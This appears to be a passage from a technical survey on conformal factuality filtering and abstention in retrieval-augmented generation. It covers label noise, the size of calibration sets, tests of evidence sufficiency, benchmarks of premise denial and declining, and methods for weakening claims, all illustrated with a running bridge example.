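*Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* lists correct annotation as an assumption alongside exchangeability. In its experiments, a single model rewrites the search queries, writes the answer, splits it into claims and labels them. With a 95% target, that model labelled 95.8% to 97.2% of the filtered responses as fully supported. With 30 calibration responses, the rule uses the largest recorded value as its threshold, which gives an expected average of 30/31, or 96.8%. Because the same model labelled both the calibration and test responses, this expectation holds whether or not its labels are correct, so the observed rates are not evidence that they are.

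The two kinds of labelling mistake have opposite effects. If an annotator wrongly marks the Tarnwick opening date as unsupported, the recorded value for that answer rises from 0.84 to 0.96. This can only raise the threshold, which withholds more content but does not weaken the guarantee. If the annotator wrongly accepts the claim about the engineer, the value falls to 0.35, which can lower the threshold and let more unsupported claims through.

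Random mistakes mostly have the first effect, because most claims are supported. In an answer with 20 supported claims, flipping 5% of labels at random gives a 64% chance that at least one of them becomes "unsupported". *IntroConformal* measured the result on image descriptions by flipping labels in the calibration set and testing against the original ones:

| Labels flipped | False claims among those kept | Responses left empty |
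|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.4% | 25% |
| 5% | 1.2% | 54% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 68% |
| 15% | Under 0.1% | 77% |

*SCOPE* (2026) found the same pattern in a system that accepts or withholds a language model's verdict on which of two responses is better. The error rate stayed below its 10% target with up to 20% of labels flipped, but at 20% many versions of the system accepted almost no verdicts. *Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction* (2022) reports that ordinary conformal prediction usually becomes too cautious when labels are noisy. It argues that users should feel safe applying the method to noisy labels, except in a few cases of adversarial noise.

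That reassurance does not apply when a language model labels support, because its mistakes are not random. A lenient model's mistakes are mostly unsupported claims labelled as supported, and at TREC, GPT-4o was more lenient than human assessors. Suppose a model misses half of all unsupported claims, whatever their score, and a failed response usually keeps just one such claim. If the model finds an error in 10% of filtered responses, the true figure is about 20%. The problem is worse if the verifier and the labelling model make the same mistakes, because the labelling model then misses the unsupported claims that the verifier scores highly.

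GPT-5.4 labelled two of the three datasets in *IntroConformal*. A single person checked a sample of 372 claims and agreed with 86% of the labels. The paper acknowledges that systematic bias could make the threshold too lenient. Cherian and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo to compare medical claims with reference answers, some of which were written by another language model.

Labelling more responses with the same model does not remove the bias. *The RAT* (2026), which studies the evaluation of RAG systems, found that large numbers of labels from a judge with many false positives could not replace even a modest number of human labels. A team can instead use human labels to estimate how far the true error rate may exceed α. The true rate is at most α plus the share of filtered responses that the model accepts in full but that contain an unsupported claim. If people check 200 filtered responses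 and find 10 of that kind, that share is about 5%, so with α = 0.10 the true error rate is at most about 15%. If that is too high, the team can recalibrate with α = 0.05 and check again.

### How many labelled responses are enough

Even with exchangeable data and perfect labels, a small calibration set can produce a poor threshold by chance. The true success rate for a given set is the share of all possible new responses whose recorded value would be at or below the threshold. To see how much this varies, replace each recorded value with its percentile among all possible responses. If the responses are independent and no values tie, the *n* percentiles behave like random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. The success rate is the *k*th smallest of them, where *k* is the rank that the conformal rule uses. It therefore follows a Beta(*k*, *n* + 1 − *k*) distribution, which has a mean of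 *k*/(*n* + 1). At α = 0.10, this gives:

| Calibration responses | Rank *k* | Mean success rate | Standard deviation | Range for 90% of calibration sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 18 | 90.0% | 6.5 points | 77% to 98% |
| 50 | 46 | 90.2% | 4.1 points | 83% to 96% |
| 500 | 451 | 90.0% | 1.3 points | 88% to 92% |

A team with 19 responses, like the one in Tarnwick, has an 8% chance of a true success rate below 80%. With 500 responses, a rate that low is practically impossible. A larger set makes shortfalls from 90% smaller but not less frequent, since the chance of a rate below 90% is 42% with 19 responses and about 48% with 500.

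A team that wants to be fairly sure of reaching 90% with its own calibration set can use a higher rank. With 500 responses, taking the 462nd value instead of the 451st gives a true success rate of at least 90% for about 96% of calibration sets. With 19 responses, even taking the largest value leaves a 14% chance of falling short. Reducing that chance to below 5% requires at least 29 responses, as with selective generation.

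Chen and colleagues had only 50 GPT-4 examples for calibration, so, judging by the table, a shortfall of three or four points in the tests above could be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the larger drop in mathematics. Group-wise guarantees require even more data, because each group needs enough responses of its own. If a team divides 500 responses equally among ten groups, each group has 50, and the chance that at least one group has a true success rate below 83% is about 40%.

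## Declining to answer when the evidence is insufficient

The Tarnwick passages name no designer, so a system asked only who designed the bridge should abstain. To recognise such questions, it needs to test whether the passages contain enough information to answer them.

### What counts as sufficient evidence

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines such a test. Retrieved text is sufficient for a question if and only if the question has a plausible answer given the information in the text. "Plausible" means that the answer is of the right kind, such as a place for a question about someone's birthplace. The test needs no reference answer, so a system can apply it to live questions. The text doesn't have to be true, so the Tarnwick history page is sufficient for the question of when the ferry stopped running even if its date is wrong.

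Evidence is sufficient if the passages contain enough information to answer the question, which can be judged before any answer exists. A claim is supported if the passages back it up. An answer can therefore be unsupported even when the evidence was sufficient. For example, the council notice contains enough information to answer what the 1952 flood did to the bridge, but the generator still got it wrong.

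The retrieved text must also resolve any ambiguity. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille. A reader may combine facts from several passages but may not invent a link between them, so knowing that Bob's mother was born in New York is not enough to say where Bob was born. Inconclusive or contradictory text is also insufficient.

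A language model can apply this test fairly well. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the definition and one worked example, agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases. An entailment model that was given the reference answer agreed on only 83%, partly because passages can contain a plausible answer that differs from the reference.

However, a system that declined whenever the evidence was insufficient would withhold many correct answers. The leading models of 2024 answered 35% to 62% of questions with insufficient evidence correctly. Some of these correct answers were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions. Others came from the model's training, either alone or combined with one missing fact that the passages supplied.

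### Admitting a gap, denying the premise and guessing

When a model lacks the evidence it needs, its possible responses can look alike in an accuracy score but affect the reader differently. In *DECLINECRAFT*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) asked models how many armour points copper horse armour provides in Minecraft. The correct answer is 4, but the game's makers added the item in July 2025, and the documents available to the models ended in March. Gemma 4 31B replied that its context listed only leather, iron, gold and diamond versions, and that it would need to know whether a copper one existed. Qwen3 32B said that the item did not exist and would therefore provide 0 points. Llama 3.3 70B, working without documents, answered 8.

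Qwen's response is a premise denial, meaning that it rejects an assumption in the question without evidence that the assumption is false. It treats missing evidence as proof of absence, so it is as unsupported as Llama's guess, although it can look like caution. A player who has the armour in front of them will ignore the denial, but a software agent may act on it.

A system should reject a question's premise when the evidence contradicts it. If a user asks how many people died when the 1952 flood destroyed the Tarnwick bridge, the system should point out that the council notice reports only damage to two arches. If the question instead assumes that a footbridge was built later, and the documents do not mention one, the system should say only that they do not mention it.

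### Documents only, or documents and memory

Whether a model should decline also depends on which sources it may use. Under one standard, it may answer only from the retrieved documents. Under the other, it may also use what it learned in training, and should decline only if neither source is enough. This choice resembles the earlier dispute over true claims that are missing from the documents, and it considerably changes test results.

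*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) uses the stricter standard. It alters pairs of questions and passages to test whether models decline when the passages do not support an answer. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) reports that the benchmark found refusal accuracy below 50% on questions with several documents.

Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro tried RefusalBench's instructions on 243 unanswerable and 299 answerable questions of their own, with six open-weight models in nine set-ups. Each model received only the top retrieved passage. The models declined 93% to 99% of the unanswerable questions, far more than the RefusalBench result would suggest. This is probably because a passage that never mentions an item is easier to recognise as inadequate than one that has been subtly altered. But the models also declined 33% to 78% of the answerable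 questions, compared with 5% to 19% when the instructions let them use their own knowledge.

In many of the extra refusals, the model was following the instructions. For more than half of the answerable questions, it received a different passage from the one used to write the question.

### DeclineCraft

It is hard to write a question that a model certainly cannot answer from memory. DeclineCraft addresses this by using Minecraft, a game that keeps changing. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro limited retrieval to 2,642 pages of the Minecraft Wiki as they stood on 31 March 2025. They used a language model to write 300 unanswerable questions from 170 pages created after that date and 700 answerable ones from the older pages, with the same method for both. A second model checked all the questions against the older pages, and the researchers reviewed every unanswerable one by hand.

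Each question begins with a short scene from the game, such as riding a horse across the plains, which causes the retriever to return related but unhelpful pages. Ten models declined an average of 50.9% of the unanswerable questions with these scenes and 57.4% without them, so a benchmark without scenes would overstate how well the models decline such questions.

The researchers tested 27 models. Thirteen can run with or without thinking (writing out intermediate reasoning before the answer), which makes 40 configurations in all. Each answered from memory alone, then with five passages retrieved once, then with up to two further rounds of retrieval whenever the model judged its passages insufficient. The averages were:

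| | No retrieval | One retrieval | Further rounds allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable: admits the gap | 17.1% | 56.4% | 46.4% |
| Unanswerable: denies the premise | 32.4% | 13.8% | 17.5% |
| Unanswerable: answers anyway | 50.5% | 29.8% | 36.1% |
| Answerable: attempts an answer | 90.6% | 97.3% | 97.9% |
| Answerable: accuracy | 24.3% | 68.5% | 69.3% |

In 38 of the 40 configurations, retrieving once significantly raised the share of knowledge gaps that the model admitted, and it lowered that share in none. Allowing further rounds of retrieval then lowered the share in 30 configurations and raised it in none, while accuracy on the answerable questions hardly changed. For example, when asked about the Sulfur Cube, a creature added after the cut-off, GPT-OSS 120B declined to answer after one retrieval. After further rounds, it found a page about the Magma Cube and asserted that the two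 were the same.

The extra text may be part of the cause, since retrieving ten passages at once instead of five also lowered the rate, from 56.8% to 51.7% across 11 models. With further rounds of searching, the rate for the same models fell to 44.9%. The experiment can't separate the effect of longer context from the effects of the follow-up searches or of asking the model to assess its own evidence.

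Larger models answered more accurately but were no better at abstaining when the evidence was insufficient. Among the 20 open-weight models, the rank correlation between size and correct abstention was −0.24. Across all 27 models, the correlation between release date and correct abstention was −0.16. Neither differs significantly from zero. Gemma 4 31B had one of the best balances, abstaining on 83.3% of the unanswerable questions and attempting 95.7% of the answerable ones. Qwen3-Next abstained on only 13.0% of the unanswerable questions.

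The finding about release dates depends on whether premise denials count as correct abstentions. If they do, newer models do better (correlation 0.47), because they deny premises more often. The effect of thinking also depends on this choice. Without retrieval, turning thinking on lowered correct abstention by 14 points on average, but just over half of the lost abstentions became premise denials, and the drop disappears when denials count as correct. The retrieval results hold under either count, although fewer configurations show a significant change under the more lenient one.

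The strict count is better here because all the items in the questions exist. But the instructions did not warn the models that the game might contain things newer than their documents. With such a warning, the models might admit they don't know in many of the cases where they now deny that an item exists, but nobody has tested this. The benchmark also covers only one game, and its commercial models are small ones such as GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, so the results may not apply to the strongest current models.

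Some guesses were also correct. GPT-OSS 120B scored 19.8% on the unanswerable questions from memory, apparently by reasoning from older rules of the game, even though its training ended before any of the newer pages existed. No other model scored higher, which suggests that none had seen the newer pages.

### Searching for answers that do not exist

In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested nine models with and without a search tool on 1,188 questions, half of them answerable. No search could settle the other half, which were about unknown facts (who won the 2030 World Cup), rested on a false premise (how many eggs tigers lay), or left out something essential (the capital of Georgia, which could be the country or the US state).

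Search raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8% and lowered correct abstention on the unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%. Much of that drop in abstention comes from one small model, Hermes 3 3B, which fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight models fell by about 2.5 points on average, and one improved slightly.

As Xie and colleagues raised the search limit for OpenAI's o4-mini from 0 to 19, its accuracy levelled off after about seven searches, but it kept getting worse at abstaining and the cost kept rising. They call this over-searching, meaning that a model keeps searching after further searches have stopped helping.

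The retrieved documents largely determined whether models declined. On unanswerable questions, six models declined only 16% to 20% of the time when every document seemed to support some answer, but 89% to 99% of the time when every document indicated that there was no answer. Documents indicating that there was no answer made up only 13% to 22% of the search results. People write far more pages about who designed a bridge, for example, than pages explaining that the designer is unknown.

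In this study even the first search did some harm, whereas in DeclineCraft it helped a great deal. The two studies used different questions and instructions. DeclineCraft's models started from a much lower rate, and the retrieved passages could show that a particular fact was missing. A page about the World Cup gives no comparable sign that the 2030 winner is unknowable. DeclineCraft's models also had explicit instructions to decline when the answer was not available, while Xie and colleagues added instructions about declining only in a later test.

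Joren and colleagues also found that models abstained less often with retrieval. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it. But all of those questions had answers, so some of the drop occurred because retrieval helped the model answer them.

### When the passages are wrong

A model that checks only whether its evidence is sufficient will still answer when that evidence is false. Setiawan tested this with three small open-weight models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, using 1,000 questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA. Each question appeared in three versions, with good passages, unhelpful passages or a mixture of both. Of these questions, 532 also had a fourth version, in which one passage supported a wrong answer. For example, a passage about the singer Tami Lynn was changed to name Anne Archer instead, and the other four passages did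 not contain the answer.

The models ran under five policies. Three were prompts: one with no advice about abstaining, one with an instruction to abstain if the context was insufficient, and one with an instruction to reason first about whether it was sufficient. The other two policies also had the model answer from memory. When the model was confident in that answer, one policy withheld the response if the answers with and without the context differed, and the other withheld it if an entailment model found that a passage contradicted the answer from memory.

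| Policy | Answers given with a misleading passage | Answers given with good passages | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 58.2% | 91.7% | 0.2% |
| Told to abstain | 41.6% | 79.3% | (baseline) |
| Reasons first | 37.8% | 78.5% | 5.3% |
| Compares with memory | 13.3% | 33.4% | 49.8% |
| Entailment check against memory | 14.0% | 54.7% | 31.0% |

The last column covers questions that the model answered correctly from good passages when told to abstain if necessary. With that instruction, models answered at most 1% of questions when the passages were merely unhelpful. When a passage was misleading, they answered 41.6%. Of those answers, 63% repeated the planted name and 3% were correct.

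These answers may not all be failures. The prompts told the models to use only the supplied context, so an answer that repeats the planted name is faithful to that context, though factually wrong. A system needs other evidence to catch the error. The models' own memory was a poor source of it, since they could answer only 12% of these questions without documents. Comparing several independently retrieved sources might work better, but Setiawan did not test that.

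### Ways to make a system abstain

The easiest method is to tell the model that it may decline to answer. When Xie and colleagues told six models that abstaining was a valid response, average correct abstention rose from 50.2% to 60.2%, and accuracy on answerable questions fell from 71.4% to 69.9%. Adding examples of good abstentions raised correct abstention to 63.4% and lowered accuracy to 69.6%. That is a good tradeoff for a few lines of text, but an instruction doesn't let the builder control precisely how often the system declines.

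Joren and colleagues used logistic regression to combine the model's stated confidence and a yes-or-no label for sufficient context into a single score. The system declined questions that scored below a threshold. The label adds information because a model can be confident for bad reasons when the passages are inadequate. However, the label alone cannot block an answer, so the system can still give a confident answer from memory.

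On HotpotQA, the combination added more than 10 points to Gemma 2 27B's accuracy on the questions it answered at its strictest settings, and more than 5 points to Gemini 1.5 Pro's when it answered about 70% of questions. On MuSiQue, another dataset, Gemma was right so rarely that the regression gave the sufficiency label no weight.

Developers can also train the generator to decline to answer. Joren and colleagues fine-tuned versions of an open-weight Mistral model on examples in which "I don't know" replaced some of the answers. These versions still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained.

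Models trained more specifically for abstention do decline more, but at a high price. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro tested two sizes of Trust-Align, which learned to answer only from retrieved documents, and Abstain-R1, which learned to say what information is missing:

| Model | Gaps admitted, before and after training | Answerable questions attempted after training | Accuracy, before and after training |
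|---|---|---|---|
| Trust-Align 3B | 35.7% → 89.3% | 43.6% | 49.1% → 22.7% |
| Trust-Align 7B | 57.0% → 89.7% | 42.7% | 57.9% → 24.5% |
| Abstain-R1 3B | 35.7% → 87.7% | 73.1% | 49.1% → 44.9% |

Both Trust-Align models were about as accurate as before on the questions they attempted, but their overall accuracy fell because they declined more than half of the answerable questions. DeclineCraft is a harsh test for them because it gives credit for answers from memory, which they were trained not to give. Much of Abstain-R1's gain came from its special prompt, since the untrained model already acknowledged 75.7% of the gaps with that prompt alone.

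Zhang and colleagues tested whether this kind of training makes a model better at choosing which questions to decline. They compared TruthRL, which rewards correct answers and penalises errors, with a confidence threshold on the untrained model, set so that both answered the same share of questions. Of the questions TruthRL declined, the untrained model had got 84.3% wrong, compared with 84.6% of those declined using a threshold on semantic entropy. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from better answers, with a net gain in correct answers equal to about 5% of the questions it answered.

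For example, suppose the untrained model gets 400 of 1,000 questions wrong. If the system declines 300 questions, and 84% of those would have been errors, it avoids 252 errors. Of the 700 answers it gives, 148 are wrong, or 21%. If training also corrects a net 35 answers, 113 are wrong, or 16%.

Zhang and colleagues therefore propose training for accuracy alone and using a separate confidence score to decide when to abstain. When both methods answered the same share of questions, this approach had an average error rate 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's, though it did better in only 17 of 27 comparisons. The gain is modest, but the approach also lets the builder adjust the confidence threshold after training.

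That threshold can also carry a statistical guarantee. Abbasi Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, score each question by how well repeated answers agree and use conformal methods to decide when to decline. The loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct answer or an abstention. It never rises as the threshold gets stricter, so conformal risk control applies directly. With 199 labelled questions and α = 0.10, the system uses the most lenient threshold that allows at most 19 wrong answers, because (19 + 1)/200 = 0.10.

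As in conformal filtering, declining counts as a success, so a system with a 10% error limit across all questions could be wrong in up to 20% of its answers if it answers only half the questions. The calibration set also has to contain a realistic proportion of unanswerable questions. Suppose a team calibrates only on answerable questions and reaches a 10% error rate. If 30% of real questions are unanswerable and the system guesses on 30% of those, the overall error rate rises to 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 30%, or 16%.

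### Whether scoring teaches models to guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that much of models' guessing comes from how developers score them. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for an error or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right then earns *p* points on average, and abstaining earns none, so a model trained to do well on these benchmarks should always guess. They propose stating a confidence target *t* in the question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for an error. With a target of 75%, an error loses three points, so guessing scores better on average than abstaining only if the model is more than 75% likely to be right. This applies the earlier cost rule but tells the model the penalty in advance.

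*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models without retrieval on 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Bigger models were hardly better at abstaining. Two models trained for reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, and they abstained less even on mathematics problems with missing information. Their written reasoning often expressed doubt that was missing from their final answers.

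The researchers also tracked abstention in one family of open models, Tülu 3, through successive stages of training. Abstention mostly improved in the early stages, then fell when the developers began rewarding answers that a program could check. These models date from 2024 and early 2025. DeclineCraft found that thinking had a similar effect in newer models without retrieval, but no overall effect when the models had retrieved passages.

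Changing the rewards may not be enough, however. TruthRL penalises errors and does abstain, but when Zhang and colleagues retrained it with different rewards for abstaining, the share of questions it answered barely changed. They cite Che and colleagues (2026), who attribute this to the training process itself, in which the signal that should adjust the answer rate fades. A penalty can therefore discourage guessing without letting developers control by how much.

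A model's willingness to decline is different from its ability to tell which questions it should decline. Better scoring mainly addresses willingness. In DeclineCraft, the models trained to abstain declined answerable questions along with unanswerable ones, and none clearly achieved a better trade-off than ordinary models.

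## What greater faithfulness costs in content

A filter that removes unsupported claims usually also removes some supported ones, such as the Tarnwick claim about the ferry. The size of the loss depends on how it is measured, and a system can score well on one measure while returning nothing to most of its users.

### Measuring the loss

Answer coverage, the share of questions that still get a non-empty answer, is the crudest measure. Claim retention, the share of generated claims that survive, is finer, but it falls even when the filter removes exactly the right claims. Chen and colleagues therefore also report the share of true claims that the filter keeps, which they call power. For the Tarnwick answer, five thresholds give:

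| Threshold | Claim retention | Supported claims kept | Unsupported share of kept claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20% | 33% | 0% |
| 0.90 | 40% | 67% | 0% |
| 0.80 | 60% | 67% | 33% |
| 0.70 | 80% | 100% | 25% |
| 0.30 | 100% | 100% | 40% |

None of these measures shows whether the remaining text still answers the question. If the user had asked how people crossed before the bridge opened, thresholds of 0.8 and 0.9 would keep two-thirds of the supported claims but drop the only one that answers the question. Chen and colleagues measure this with sufficient correctness, which is whether an output contains enough correct information, judged against the reference text, for a reader to recover the answer. The metric also works for biographies, which have no single right answer to match.

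An output can fail that test because the filter removed necessary information or because the generator never wrote it. To isolate the filter's effect, they also compute the rate only for responses that were sufficient before filtering. The two rates differed most on mathematics and search questions, so more of the unfiltered answers to those questions must have lacked the necessary information.

A filtered solution to a math problem can be free of errors and still lack the correct final answer. Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, filtered GPT-4's solutions to competition problems with a 90% factuality target. Of the filtered solutions that contained no error, only 64% included a correct final answer.

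### The risk–coverage curve

A risk–coverage curve plots the error rate of the kept content against the share of content kept, with one point for each threshold. "Coverage" can refer to questions, claims or some measure of information. In the Tarnwick table, the second column gives each point's horizontal position and the last column gives its height.

The area under the curve summarises it in one number, and lower is better. For the five Tarnwick points, this area is the average height, about 20%. If the verifier had scored the ferry claim above the engineer claim, the heights would be 0%, 0%, 0%, 25% and 40%, and the average would fall to 13%.

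Counting claims treats an exact date of birth and a statement that someone was a person as equal losses. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, instead weight each claim by how much it narrows the possibilities:

*I*(*c*) = 1 − log(number of entities that fit the claim) / log(number of entities of that kind)

Wikidata, a public database, lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London. The claim that someone was born in London therefore carries 0.39 units of information. "Born in England" is true of 135,340 people and carries 0.28 units, and "is a person" carries none. By this measure, replacing London with England loses about 30% of the claim's information, while deleting the claim loses all of it.

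### Empty answers that count as successes

Conformal filtering counts an empty response as a success, so every success is either an empty response or a non-empty one that is fully supported:

P(success) = P(empty) + P(non-empty) × P(fully supported | non-empty)

A user who receives an answer cares about the last factor. Rearranging the identity shows what the guarantee implies for it:

P(fully supported | non-empty) ≥ 1 − α / P(non-empty)

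At α = 0.05, if a system answers half of its questions, the guarantee is that at least 90% of its answers contain no unsupported claims. This floor falls to 50% if the system answers a tenth of its questions. If it answers 5% or fewer, the guarantee allows every answer to contain an unsupported claim.

Rubin-Toles and colleagues point out that a system can meet such a target trivially, by removing all claims from a random share of responses. A useful filter has to do better than this. If 65% of responses are fully supported before filtering, withholding 86% of all responses at random raises the share with no unsupported claims to 95%, but the answers users still see are no more reliable than before.

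### What a 95% target leaves

In *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (October 2026), Rehman and Yeh applied conformal filtering to an agentic system, in which a language model decides after each search whether to search again. Their study *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (September 2026) used a system that rewrites its query after each search and stops by a fixed rule. Both studies allowed up to three searches.

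Both are small. They used 60 questions from each of three datasets, with 30 for calibration and 30 for testing, and averaged the results over 100 random splits of the same 60 responses. They scored claims with the Conformal-RAG method or a close variant of it. In each test, the model that wrote the answers also labelled their claims. With a 95% target, the results for the two OpenAI models were:

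| Model and system | Dataset | Answer coverage | Claim retention | Non-empty answers fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, multi-hop | HotpotQA | 10.8% | 5.2% | 78.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini, multi-hop | Natural Questions | 9.7% | 4.4% | 71.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini, multi-hop | TriviaQA | 48.4% | 31.1% | 95.1% |
| GPT-6 Luna, agentic | HotpotQA | 36.5% | 23.6% | 95.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna, agentic | Natural Questions | 17.2% | 10.7% | 89.1% |
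| GPT-6 Luna, agentic | TriviaQA | 51.2% | 43.2% | 95.6% |

The second row's overall success rate of 96.4% counts empty responses as successes, and they account for 90.3 points of it. The other 6.1 points come from the 9.7% of responses that were not empty, so about 63% of the non-empty responses were fully supported, not 71.7%.

The paper's figure is higher because the paper calculates the share within each split and then averages those shares, so a split with one answer counts as much as a split with ten. In about half of the splits, the highest-scoring unsupported claim falls in the calibration half. This sets the threshold so high that few answers pass, and all are fully supported. In the other splits, the threshold is lower, more answers pass, and at least one contains an unsupported claim. Pooling the answers gives a better idea of what a user would see. In an average split, about three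 of the 30 test questions got an answer, and one of those answers contained an unsupported claim.

Across the study's six combinations of model and dataset, between 56% and 76% of responses were fully supported without any filtering. The figure of 63% after filtering therefore suggests that the filter was hardly selecting the better answers, and that withholding answers at random might have worked as well. Raising the target from 85% to 95% did not help either. For GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions, answer coverage fell from 46.4% to 9.7%, while the reported share of non-empty answers that were fully supported fell from 74.3% to 71.7%.

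The small calibration set makes the loss worse. With 30 calibration responses, a 95% target uses the largest recorded value and has an expected success rate of 96.8%, so the filter is stricter than the user asked for. For GPT-6 Luna on HotpotQA, raising the target from 92.5%, which uses the second-largest value, to 95% reduced answer coverage from 67.3% to 36.5%.

The same arithmetic suggests that the agentic figures are also too high. If overall success for GPT-6 Luna on Natural Questions was close to the expected 96.8%, pooling would put the fully supported share of its non-empty answers at about 81%, rather than the 89.1% in the table. That is still clearly better than the 65.3% without filtering. The system answered 17% of the questions with the filter, but it could have answered only about 9% if it had withheld answers at random to reach the same overall success.

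### Moving along the curve or shifting it

Choosing a stricter α moves a system along its risk–coverage curve, so it makes fewer errors but keeps less content. Cherian and colleagues let the stated probability vary from question to question, which selects a different point on the curve for each question. Neither approach changes the curve itself. CiteGuard kept 86% to 92% of supported claims at a 10% error level, but such a result describes one point on one system's curve.

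Better retrieval, generation or verification can let a system keep more content at the same error rate. Retrieval can matter more than the size of the generator. When Chen and colleagues supplied the relevant Wikipedia page, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B wrote biographies of little-known people that were about as sufficient as those by Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1.

How much a better generator helps depends on the target. Rehman and Yeh gave GPT-6 Luna and the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B the same TriviaQA questions. Before filtering, 85.3% of GPT-6 Luna's responses and 66.8% of Llama's were fully supported. At an 80% target, GPT-6 Luna kept 98% of its claims and Llama kept 75%. At a 95% target, however, Llama answered more of the questions than GPT-6 Luna (60% versus 51%).

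One likely reason is that a strict threshold depends on the few unsupported claims with the highest scores, and both models' claims were scored with the same embedding method. A stronger generator makes fewer mistakes, but those that remain may still look relevant to a retrieved passage and so score highly. Differences in labelling could also contribute, because each model judged its own claims. If the first explanation is right, a better verifier would help more than a better generator when targets are strict. Cherian and colleagues' improved score is one example of a better verifier.

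Another option is to train the generator to judge its own claims. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026), for instance, describes a method in which the model reasons claim by claim and assigns each one a confidence that a filter can use.

### A limit that no threshold can escape

A threshold can use only the information in the scores. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, prove a version of this for memorised facts. In their setup, a small random fraction of a large set of plausible claims is true. The model sees every true claim in training and later scores all the claims in the set, and a threshold determines which are accepted.

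Let *R* be the amount of information, per true claim, that the scores carry about which claims are true. If a share *q* of the true claims passes the threshold, then the share *f* of false claims that also passes has a lower bound:

*f* ≥ exp(−(*R* + *h*(*q*)) / *q*)

where *h*(*q*) = −*q* ln *q* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *q*). The bound holds in the limit as true claims become a vanishing fraction of the set. With *R* = 3 (about 4.3 bits), accepting every true claim means accepting at least 5.0% of the false ones. Giving up a tenth of the true claims lowers the minimum to 2.5%, and giving up half lowers it to 0.06%, but it never reaches zero while any fixed share of true claims gets through. To halve the minimum without losing any true claims, the scores need one more bit of information per fact.

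The theorem assumes that nothing about a claim indicates whether it is true, which fits arbitrary facts such as birthdays better than facts that follow from a rule. It also does not apply directly to a verifier that reads retrieved text, because the passages supply information that the model need not remember. Xu, Guo and colleagues mention this as a reason to use retrieval. Scores based on the generator's own memory, such as how often it repeats a claim, are closer to the case they study.

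If supported and unsupported claims had the same distribution of scores, every threshold would pass the same share of both, and filtering would only shorten the answer. Embedding scores on HaluEval came close to this.

### Weakening a claim instead of deleting it

Deleting a whole claim loses supported content when only one detail lacks support. The system could instead weaken "A flood destroyed the bridge in 1952" to "A flood affected the bridge in 1952", which the council notice establishes. Weakening the claim about Edmund Varley would preserve little, because removing his name would leave only the claim that someone designed the bridge.

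Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified*, describe a system that writes one vaguer version of each claim. It keeps the original if its score is high enough, uses the vaguer version if only that one passes, and otherwise drops the claim. They tested it on 11,705 claims that GPT-5.4 wrote in response to 2,280 prompts. Their utility measure gives 1 point for a supported original claim, 0.6 for a supported vaguer one, 0 for an omission and −1 for an unsupported claim, then averages over all claims:

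| Policy | Claims shown | Supported share of claims shown | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 11,705 | 92.3% | 0.846 |
| Withhold whole answers | 7,365 | 98.3% | 0.607 |
| Delete claims | 10,823 | 98.8% | 0.902 |
| Weaken or delete claims | 11,085 | 98.7% | 0.913 |

Withholding whole answers did worse than no filtering, because most of the discarded claims were supported. Weakening claims scored only slightly higher than deleting them and left in a few more unsupported ones, so deletion would score higher if the penalty for an unsupported claim were roughly nine points or more instead of one.

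Goren and colleagues found a larger benefit when each claim could be made vaguer by several degrees. For example, removing "very first" from the false statement that a telescope took the very first pictures of an exoplanet makes it true. Compared with deleting claims, making them vaguer reduced the area under the risk–coverage curve by an average of 21% on biographies and 13% on questions about other subjects, across five models. The comparison relies on their information measure, which counts a vague claim as partly informative whether or not a reader would find it useful.

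Hedging keeps the detail and adds a warning, as in "Edmund Varley may have designed the bridge". In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025) object that readers cannot tell what probability "likely" or "I guess" stands for. Even "an 80% chance" might describe how sure the model is rather than how often such statements are right. Hedging also doesn't solve the filter's earlier problem, because no passage supports even a tentative link between Varley and the bridge.

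They prefer to express uncertainty by making a less precise statement. Their method samples many answers to a question, starts with the most common one and adds similar answers until the group contains a chosen share of the samples. A language model then writes a claim that covers the whole group. If the samples dated Brexit mostly to 2020 but sometimes to 2019, the claim would cover both years.

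Rewriting a true claim to make it vaguer can make it false if the rewrite is done badly. Errors may therefore rise as the setting gets stricter, which complicates the statistical guarantee, so Jiang and colleagues choose the level of vagueness with the Learn Then Test method.

### Repairing claims from the source

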